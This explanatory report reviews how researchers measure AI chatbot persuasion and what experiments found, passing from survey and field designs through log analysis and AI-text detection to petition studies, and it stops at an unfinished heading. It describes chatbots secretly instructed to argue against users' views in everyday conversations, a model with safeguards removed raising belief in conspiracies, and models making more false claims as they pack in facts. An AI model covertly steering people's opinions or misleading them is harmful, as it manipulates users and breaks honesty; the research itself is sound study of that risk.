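In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign paid participants to see or discuss something and then ask everyone the same questions. Because chance alone decides who goes into which group, the groups should differ on average only in what they saw. The average treatment effect is the gap between their answers:

average treatment effect = mean of the treated group − mean of the control group

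Suppose 500 people talk with a chatbot that argues for a ballot measure, while another 500 talk with it about the weather. Afterwards, 50% of the first group support the measure, compared with 40% of the second, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 16 points. For answers on a five-point scale, researchers often divide the gap between the groups' average answers by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary. A gap of 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.25 is an effect of 0.32 standard deviations.

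The experiment fixes exposure at 100%, so its result is not a forecast, though people often read it as one. Participants also drop out before follow-up surveys. Chen and colleagues had 5,198 participants in their first experiment, of whom 3,412 remained five weeks later. If the people the chatbot had persuaded were more willing to come back, the later estimate would be too high, so researchers check whether the groups lost similar people.

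A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive a text seems, but this is a poor substitute for measuring how much it changes their opinions. Suppose a moving message gets an average rating of 7 out of 10 and raises support by 2 points, while a dry one gets a 5 and raises support by 6 points. Even if the people in each audience who gave higher ratings also changed their minds more, a researcher who used average ratings to choose between the messages would pick the less persuasive one.

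Messages that people rate as persuasive do not always change what they intend to do. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports research from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in which people rated several messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate groups. Across three studies, none consistently raised people's intention to follow the guidelines more than the standard message did. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for classing its o1 model as a medium persuasion risk mainly on the basis of persuasiveness ratings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overstate persuasion, and uses the outcome in each study that came closest to a real change in belief or behaviour.

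Replacing the participants with AI is cheaper still, but the results are even harder to interpret. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. In most of the tests, another language model plays the person to be persuaded or judges the attempt. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The rankings differed partly because some models refused the manipulative tasks and scored zero on them, so the scores reflect both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to try.

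### Field experiments

In a field experiment, researchers randomly vary part of a product, such as a message it shows, and people use the product as they choose over weeks or months. Many participants never see the message, so researchers start with the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control, whether or not they saw the message.

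Suppose a provider instructs its chatbot to argue for a ballot measure with 1,000 randomly chosen users, and leaves it unchanged for another 1,000. The argument comes up in conversation with 40% of the treated users and none of the others. At the end, 52% of the treated group and 50% of the control group support the measure, so the intention-to-treat effect is 2 points. The effect on the people actually reached is larger:

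effect on those reached = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in exposure between the groups

Dividing the 2-point difference across the whole group by the 0.4 share who were reached gives an effect of 5 points among those people. This matches the head count, since 5% of the 400 people reached is 20 extra supporters, or 2% of the whole group. Comparing the 400 directly with the 600 whom the argument never reached would be wrong, because people who discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who ask it for recipes, and the random assignment did not remove that difference.

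Dividing by exposure requires two assumptions. The instruction must affect opinion only through the exposure the researchers counted, and it must not make anyone less likely to encounter the argument. If the instruction also made the chatbot's other answers about the economy gloomier, for example, the estimate of the argument's effect would wrongly include the effect of those answers.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla used this method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), with 3,160 people on a chatbot platform they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Assignment to this group moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction and raised the share of people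 who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those reached.

The study also included a conventional survey experiment, in which a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. The two figures come from different treatments. Someone counted as "reached" in the field experiment may have encountered the argument once, in passing, weeks before the final survey.

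Field experiments are closer to ordinary life but rarely match it exactly. In one, Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, few participants had encountered the argument, so the researchers added features to the platform that encouraged talk about the economy.

Effects as small as those in the argument from scale are also very hard to detect. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, a study would need about four million participants to distinguish an effect on one person in a thousand from chance. Studies that randomise individuals also miss any influence that spreads between them. If treated users persuade friends in the control group, opinion shifts in both groups and the measured difference shrinks.

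### Log analysis

AI companies hold records of users' conversations with their models. In log analysis, a language model sorts a sample of these conversations into categories, so researchers can measure how common each category is without relying on users to remember or report what they did. The records have no control group, so they can show that a user asked for advice but not what she would have done without it.

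Rare events cause a more technical problem. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. The classifying model catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations, which sounds accurate. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Event occurred | Event didn't occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
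| Flagged | 90 | about 500 | about 590 |

About 85% of the flags are false, and the event looks almost six times as common as it is. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who track rule-breaking posts at Pinterest, give the general formula and a correction that reverses it:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

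true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, the correction is (0.59% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%), which gives the true rate of 0.1%. But it works only if researchers know the false-positive rate very precisely. If they assumed 0.4%, the corrected rate would be about double the true rate, and if they assumed 0.6%, it would be negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, avoids this problem by applying the correction only within a preselected group of reports where cases were about a thousand times as common.

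Sharma and colleagues also worked in two steps when they rated Claude conversations for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads users to form distorted beliefs, adopt values that aren't their own or act in ways they would regret. A small model selected about 7% of the conversations, and a stronger model rated those. They checked the stronger model's ratings against a human's on 350 judgements from 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one severity level 96% of the time.

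This check is too small to show how many of the rarest flags are correct. The most common severe category, potential to distort beliefs about reality, was flagged in 0.076% of conversations. If the two steps together wrongly flagged 0.05% of conversations for this category, about two-thirds of its flags would be false. Even a test on 3,000 ordinary conversations with no false flags would show only that the false-positive rate was probably below 0.1%. The true rate of severe cases could also be higher than the measured rate, because both models miss some real cases.

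The wording of the question also matters. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations, which it believed no AI company had done before. The groups were a Stanford lab studying how people work with AI and what they delegate to it, an Oxford lab studying how users feel, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation in a sample of roughly 250,000. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes, not the conversations.

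Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how Claude can mislabel conversations. If a question asks what problem occurred without allowing the answer "none", Claude will find a problem in every conversation. If asked about a user's attitude to running, it might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. It can also exaggerate, labelling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic had checked how accurately the tool identified conversation topics, but not how accurately it judged Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

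Outside researchers had little chance to catch such mistakes. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but people in it chat more casually than Claude's users. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

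Anthropic also controlled access. It chose three groups it already knew, ran the analysis on its own servers and had the final say over which results to share. It removed or redacted about 2 to 3% of the categories, mainly those describing how users got around its safeguards. The groups were free to publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic released the same aggregated data to the public. The pilot left out business customers, so it can't show how institutions use Claude.

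### Word frequencies and detectors

Researchers who want to know how much published text AI has written usually have no logs to consult. They can use the fact that language models favour certain words. If a share *a* of the sentences in a collection comes from AI, then the frequency of a word in the whole collection is a weighted average:

observed frequency = (1 − *a*) × human frequency + *a* × AI frequency

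*a* = (observed frequency − human frequency) ÷ (AI frequency − human frequency)

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 11% of AI-written sentences, and researchers find it in 2% of the sentences in this year's papers. The estimated share of AI-written sentences in those papers is (2 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1), or 10%.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed the method to study peer reviews at AI conferences. They took the human word frequencies from older reviews and the AI frequencies from reviews a model wrote under the same instructions. They used all non-technical adjectives rather than a single word, and calculated which share of AI text best explained the whole pattern. The method can find a small shift across thousands of reviews but cannot identify which ones AI wrote. It measures only the origin of the wording, so testing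 whether AI makes texts more alike requires measures of similarity.

Errors mostly come from the human baseline. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied a version of the method to research abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when the true share of AI-written text was practically zero. The average estimate was 4.4%. Estimates were below 1% in mathematics and physics but reached 17% in economics and management and in the arts and humanities, where people already wrote a little more like a chatbot. Using a separate baseline for each country and field made the estimates much more even, but the average stayed at 4 to 5%. In the invented example, if people in the field had always used the word in 1.5% of sentences, the estimated AI share would fall from 10% to about 5%.

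The frequency of particular words in AI-assisted text also changes over time. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in research abstracts soon after researchers publicly named them as signs of ChatGPT in spring 2024. Writers may have started deleting these words while still using AI, in which case estimates of AI use based on old word lists would be too low.

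Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero classify one text at a time. Liang and colleagues considered the detectors of 2024 too unreliable for their purpose, but detectors have since improved. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, and each wrongly labelled very few as AI. General-purpose language models can now detect AI text too, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports false-positive rates near zero.

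Text that a person wrote and AI edited is harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had AI lightly edit human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of them and GPTZero 38 to 49%, depending on when the originals were published. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been rewritten again to look human. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two detectors on 1,000 articles and found that they agreed on 88%. When they disagreed, Pangram nearly always labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human.

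Estimates differ partly because researchers define AI prose differently. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even when the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram counts it only when the editing passes a threshold. Two studies of the same newspaper could therefore report very different AI shares without either making a mistake.

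### Comparisons over time

When researchers can't run an experiment, they often compare data from before and after an AI system arrived. The simplest version attributes the whole change to AI. A better version first estimates what would have happened if the earlier trend had continued. For example, if a word's use rose by 2 per million words each year and reached 18 in 2022, the trend would put it at 24 in 2025. If it actually reached 30, only 6 of the 12 additional uses per million words need another explanation.

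*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses this approach on 25 years of abstracts, looking for words whose frequency rose well above the earlier trend. For speech, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that most of the words chatbots overuse had become more common in unscripted spoken English. Many were already rising before 2022, so chatbots may have picked up a change already under way and perhaps sped it up. To show that AI caused the change, researchers would have to follow the same speakers for years and record how much AI-written language each one read or heard.

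A comparison group can remove changes that affect everyone. Suppose one provider's model starts to answer questions about rent control more favourably in March. By June, support for rent control has risen from 40% to 46% among its users, and from 42% to 47% among users of a rival chatbot. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

(46 − 40) − (47 − 42) = 1 percentage point

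The other 5 points presumably come from something that reached both groups, such as rising rents. In a staggered comparison, the rival makes the same change later, say in September. If its users then shift by a similar amount, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation.

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. People who like a provider's new answers might switch to it, which would raise support among its users without changing anyone's mind. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. They don't attribute the increase to the models, because the kind of people who send feedback may also have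 changed.

### Self-reports

Self-report surveys are the easiest way to learn who uses AI and why, and they can cover products whose companies don't share their logs. They are much less reliable for measuring influence, because respondents would have to know what they would have thought without the AI.

Suppose 1,000 voters use a chatbot and it changes the votes of 100. Only 30 of them realise it, while 50 of the other 900 wrongly say it changed theirs. A survey would report 80 changed votes, which looks close to the truth, but 50 of those 80 people are wrong and 70 of the real cases are missing. The formula for classifier errors also applies here, because people are misclassifying themselves.

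People can be unsure whether they have even been exposed to AI, and some in the Pew survey didn't know whether they had seen AI search summaries. User satisfaction is also a poor guide to harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. These users may have liked being flattered or may have wanted someone else to decide, and researchers can't tell which from a rating.

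### Matching designs to steps

The table matches each design to the steps between using an AI system and acting on what it produced.

| Design | Steps it can test | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Acceptance, and persistence if there is a follow-up | The groups lose similar people before the follow-up |
| Field experiment | Exposure, acceptance and persistence, and action where researchers can observe it | People use the product much as they normally would |
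| Log analysis | Use and exposure | False flags are few compared with real cases |
| Word frequencies and detectors | Use, in written work | The human baseline fits the field and period |
| Comparison over time | Any step that leaves a record, including action | Nothing else changed at the same time, or it changed equally for the comparison group |
| Self-report | Use, and people's beliefs about the other steps | People know the answer and are willing to give it |

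## How far chatbots move opinions and actions in experiments

When researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade people, a few minutes of conversation typically shifts their opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by much more. These results come from survey experiments, so they apply only to people who hear the argument.

An early and influential experiment dealt with belief in conspiracy theories, which some psychologists thought resisted evidence because it meets a psychological need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who had rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 would typically end near 64, and the effect remained two months later.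 Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes a later experiment in which such arguments worked even on people who thought they were talking with a human expert. This suggests that people were persuaded by the arguments rather than by any special faith in AI.

Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. With its safeguards removed, the model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version did nearly the same. Participants rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy, and they trusted AI more afterwards. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. The participants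 started out undecided, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot can convince a firm sceptic as easily as it can change a believer's mind.

### Candidates and ballot measures

Views of presidential candidates are harder to change, since most voters already have a party and an opinion. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, reports an average shift of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained after a month.

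People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than those who already supported the candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points according to Waldron, but 2.3 points according to Czarnek, one of the study's authors, who is quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

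The experiments weren't designed to explain why the US effects were smaller, but the most likely reason is that Americans had already made up their minds about Harris and especially Trump. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift in the project came from about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, and that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments found the same difference between candidates and ballot measures. Timing is a less convincing explanation, because the American conversations took place two months before the vote and the Canadian ones in the final week, when campaign research would predict weaker effects.

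Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have made some more guarded and led others to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so the size of the effect without such a warning is uncertain.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of why chatbots persuade. It was a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

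The chatbot moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points across all its versions, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers then compared different models, training methods and instructions.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
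| Conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing. Anyone can download a small open model, so persuasive chatbots aren't limited to large companies, and a developer's safeguards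 wouldn't stop someone who trained their own.

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in the later training OpenAI gave them. A provider can therefore make its model considerably more persuasive without making it larger. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion among commercial models, though each company trains its models differently, which could hide a link.

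The tiny gain from tailoring suggests that the kind of targeting Cambridge Analytica claimed to do would add little persuasive effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than a point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), which reports an earlier experiment, found no statistically detectable advantage for tailored GPT-4 messages, as one would expect if the true gain is under half a point. But these experiments tested only the value of a profile, and every version of the chatbot could still respond to doubts that came up in the conversation.

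### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues think chatbots persuade mainly by supplying large amounts of information. They randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies that draw on psychology did worse than that plain instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and asks about people's own experiences. Human canvassers, however, have had success with deep canvassing.

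The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between versions of the chatbot.

Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. The researchers used an AI fact-checker, which they compared with professional human fact-checkers, and found that 81% of the claims were accurate overall. When they told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the election experiments, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

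The false claims appear to be a by-product of this search for material, not the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Requiring accuracy may reduce persuasion more when the conclusion is false. In the conspiracy experiments, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

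The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move opinion by about 16 points on average and 26 among people who disagreed, while getting 30% of its claims wrong. The most alarming figures in news coverage come from this estimate, which describes a system that someone would have to build specifically to persuade people.

Other researchers have not consistently reproduced the advantage of telling models to use facts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models either a plain instruction to persuade or the same fact-based instruction that Hackenburg's team had used. Across 19,145 participants and two American issues, the fact-based instruction gave no overall advantage. In their second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17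 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

The researchers then had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Shifts were no larger in conversations with more named sources and numbers. They were largest when the chatbot urged the participant to do something, such as call a state representative, and smaller when it argued against the participant's position. But the chatbot chose when to use each strategy, so it may have urged action mostly on people who had already begun to agree, and argued most with people who would not change their minds.

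The evidence for information density has a similar weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a chatbot's tone. In the Canadian election experiment, barring the chatbot from using facts cut its effect by more than half, but Chen, Kalla and Le object that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation in general. In Britain, many models were clearly more persuasive when told to use facts. It is less certain that the facts themselves caused most of the persuasion, and on two familiar American issues, participants may already have heard most of the relevant facts.

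### Advertisements, fixed messages and human persuaders

Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in a 2025 study that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign videos, but new experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le in August 2025 found that chatbots were more persuasive. They randomly assigned participants to talk with one of four models or to watch an unrelated video, and on one of the two issues a third group watched a campaign advertisement. The table shows their results alongside the fixed-message comparisons of Hackenburg and colleagues.

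| Chatbot and alternative | Effect of chatbot | Effect of alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Four models on in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants; 30–60 second video | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Four models against a higher minimum wage; 30–60 second video | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o on British issues; 200-word message | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.5 on British issues; 200-word message | 10.5 | 6.9 |

The American and British figures use different scales. The American figures are percentage-point increases in the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as much as someone who moved further. The British figures are average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100, so a shift of 10 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. The 20 points for tuition therefore don't show that the American chatbots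 were twice as persuasive as GPT-4o.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker than the other three because a technical fault left its video advertisement blank. The researchers instead used the advertisement's effect from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots also had more time to persuade participants. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot, while the advertisements lasted a minute at most.

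Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the chatbots' new advantage to better models, which is plausible, but they didn't test an older model alongside the new ones. Results for the same model also differed between their two experiments. Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, moved opinion by 19 and 13 points on the two issues in August, but by only 12 and 11 in November, when each participant faced a chatbot arguing against their own view. If a change of design can alter one model's results that much, comparing separate experiments is a poor way to detect progress. The claim that Lin's chatbots were about four times as persuasive as advertisements has the same problem, because the figures for advertisements came from studies of earlier elections.

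Comparisons between models within the same experiment are safer. In both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok was generally the least persuasive, with OpenAI's and Google's models in between. The companies have since released newer models. Safeguards had little effect, as only one conversation across the two experiments ended with a model declining to take its assigned side.

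Researchers also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This conflicts less with the British results than it seems to, because their smaller study could easily have missed a three-point advantage that the British experiments had enough participants to detect.

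The gap is smaller when AI is compared with human persuaders. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, a review that pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants, reports no significant overall difference between language models and people. Huang and Wang reviewed 121 experiments and, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found AI and humans equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI worse at changing intentions. However, their review included AI newsreaders, which have little in common with a chatbot that answers objections. Tadepalli's view that the best models now out-persuade expert humans could be right even if the average AI system in past studies was no more persuasive than people.

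### From opinions to actions

Campaigns want people to vote, donate or sign something, but nearly all of these studies measured only what people said they thought. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, that tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign a real petition. Each participant was assigned a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. A chatbot tried to persuade some participants to sign without revealing this aim, while the control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with a chatbot. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a petition website and agree to receive updates.

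The conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026, which used newer models and instructions designed to produce action. Participants also gave slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition, about 8 pence on average from bonuses of between 50 pence and £4. In another task, where participants could raise money by clicking repeatedly on a screen, the chatbot group clicked a little more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition.

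The researchers also found no detectable correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it won. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. But eight strategies are too few to rule out a correlation. The standard 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

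Comparing the strategies gives better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of the petition but the least effective way to get them to sign it.

| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
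| Asking for small commitments, then larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the weakest strategy worked well, and the best beat it by only 7.5 points. Getting people to talk to the chatbot may therefore matter more for persuading them to act than finding the right technique.

The effects on opinions and actions seem to have differed partly because they occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who did. A chatbot might persuade a woman who has long wanted the government to do more about child poverty to sign her first petition without changing her opinion. A study that measured only opinions would record no influence on her. It would also miss that a man who came to agree with the petition never signed it.

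Studies that measure only opinions can show how far opinions move, but their rankings are a less dependable guide to action. The model or instruction that shifts opinions most could produce the fewest votes or donations. This limitation applies to most of the research on information density, tailoring and model size. A safety test based on opinions alone could also pass a model that is unusually good at mobilising people who already agree.

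Signing a petition takes little effort, and participants could do it moments after the conversation. Some may also have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To influence a vote, the chatbot's effect would usually have to last for days or weeks. If it fades as quickly as GPT-4o's effect on opinions did, more than half of it would be gone within a month.

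## Whether chatbots persuade people in everyday use

In the experiments on opinions and petitions, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. In everyday use, people mostly ask chatbots about work, homework and the household, so a company that wanted to change their politics would have to insert its argument into those conversations. Velez and colleagues did this for eight weeks in a field experiment on universal basic income, released in November 2026. The covert argument changed opinions about a tenth as much as one open conversation on the same subject.

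### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The study's chatbot resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice and image tools, and ran on either the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could upload a summary of the information it had about them. During the first four weeks, participants got used to the study's chatbot by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

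In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of basic income. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary version for eight weeks, but their final survey included a conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The covert version had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences about basic income when a conversation turned to jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It was to do this at most once per conversation, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". For example, if a supporter of basic income asked how automation might affect her job, the answer might have included a remark that unconditional payments are a costly way to help people who lose their jobs. If the remark came in a closing paragraph that a second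 model judged forced, the platform deleted the paragraph before the user saw it.

Velez and colleagues picked basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easier to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday questions about money and work.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
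|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% range for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Measured in standard deviations, the covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support is not distinguishable from zero. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect or any sign of one building up. On the five-point scale, eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions about as much as one campaign advertisement changed opinions of a presidential candidate in Coppock and colleagues' experiments.

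### Why the effect was so small

Only 60% of participants in the covert group ever saw the chatbot mention basic income. The group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in roughly 3.4% of them. If those mentions had been spread randomly across the conversations, nearly 90% of the group would have seen at least one. Fewer did because some people's conversations offered far more openings for the topic than others'.

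After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. They estimate that without these additions, reaching even 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

The chatbot also didn't always argue its assigned side when it mentioned basic income. It often granted the policy's benefits before expressing doubts, and sometimes it hedged altogether. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, which puts the effect on those reached at about 0.07 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the 0.36 from an open conversation. If rare exposure were the whole explanation, the people reached would have moved by 0.36, and the average effect of assignment would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or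 about 0.18. Rare exposure therefore roughly halved the effect. The rest of the gap, a further cut of about four-fifths, arose among people who did hear the argument.

The models could persuade people when they discussed basic income openly. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, open conversations moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. A passing remark is a much weaker treatment. Covert conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in open ones, and the remarks came while the user was trying to do something else.

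Timing probably matters too. People in the open conversation answered the survey straight afterwards, while someone in the covert group might have read the remark a month earlier. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with a suitable opening within a day of the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it after seeing the results and because people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

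A pilot on the same platform shows how quickly such effects can fade. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the effect of an open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.2 within three weeks. Part of the tenfold gap may therefore come from measuring the open conversation's effect when it was largest.

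Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to persuade people more. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for the argument they would provide. The third of the group with the most predicted openings heard the argument 1.87 times on average, and the third with the fewest heard it 0.78 times, but views shifted no more in the first third than in the second. However, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the overall effect, and nobody in the experiment heard the argument anywhere near daily.

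### What a more determined company could do

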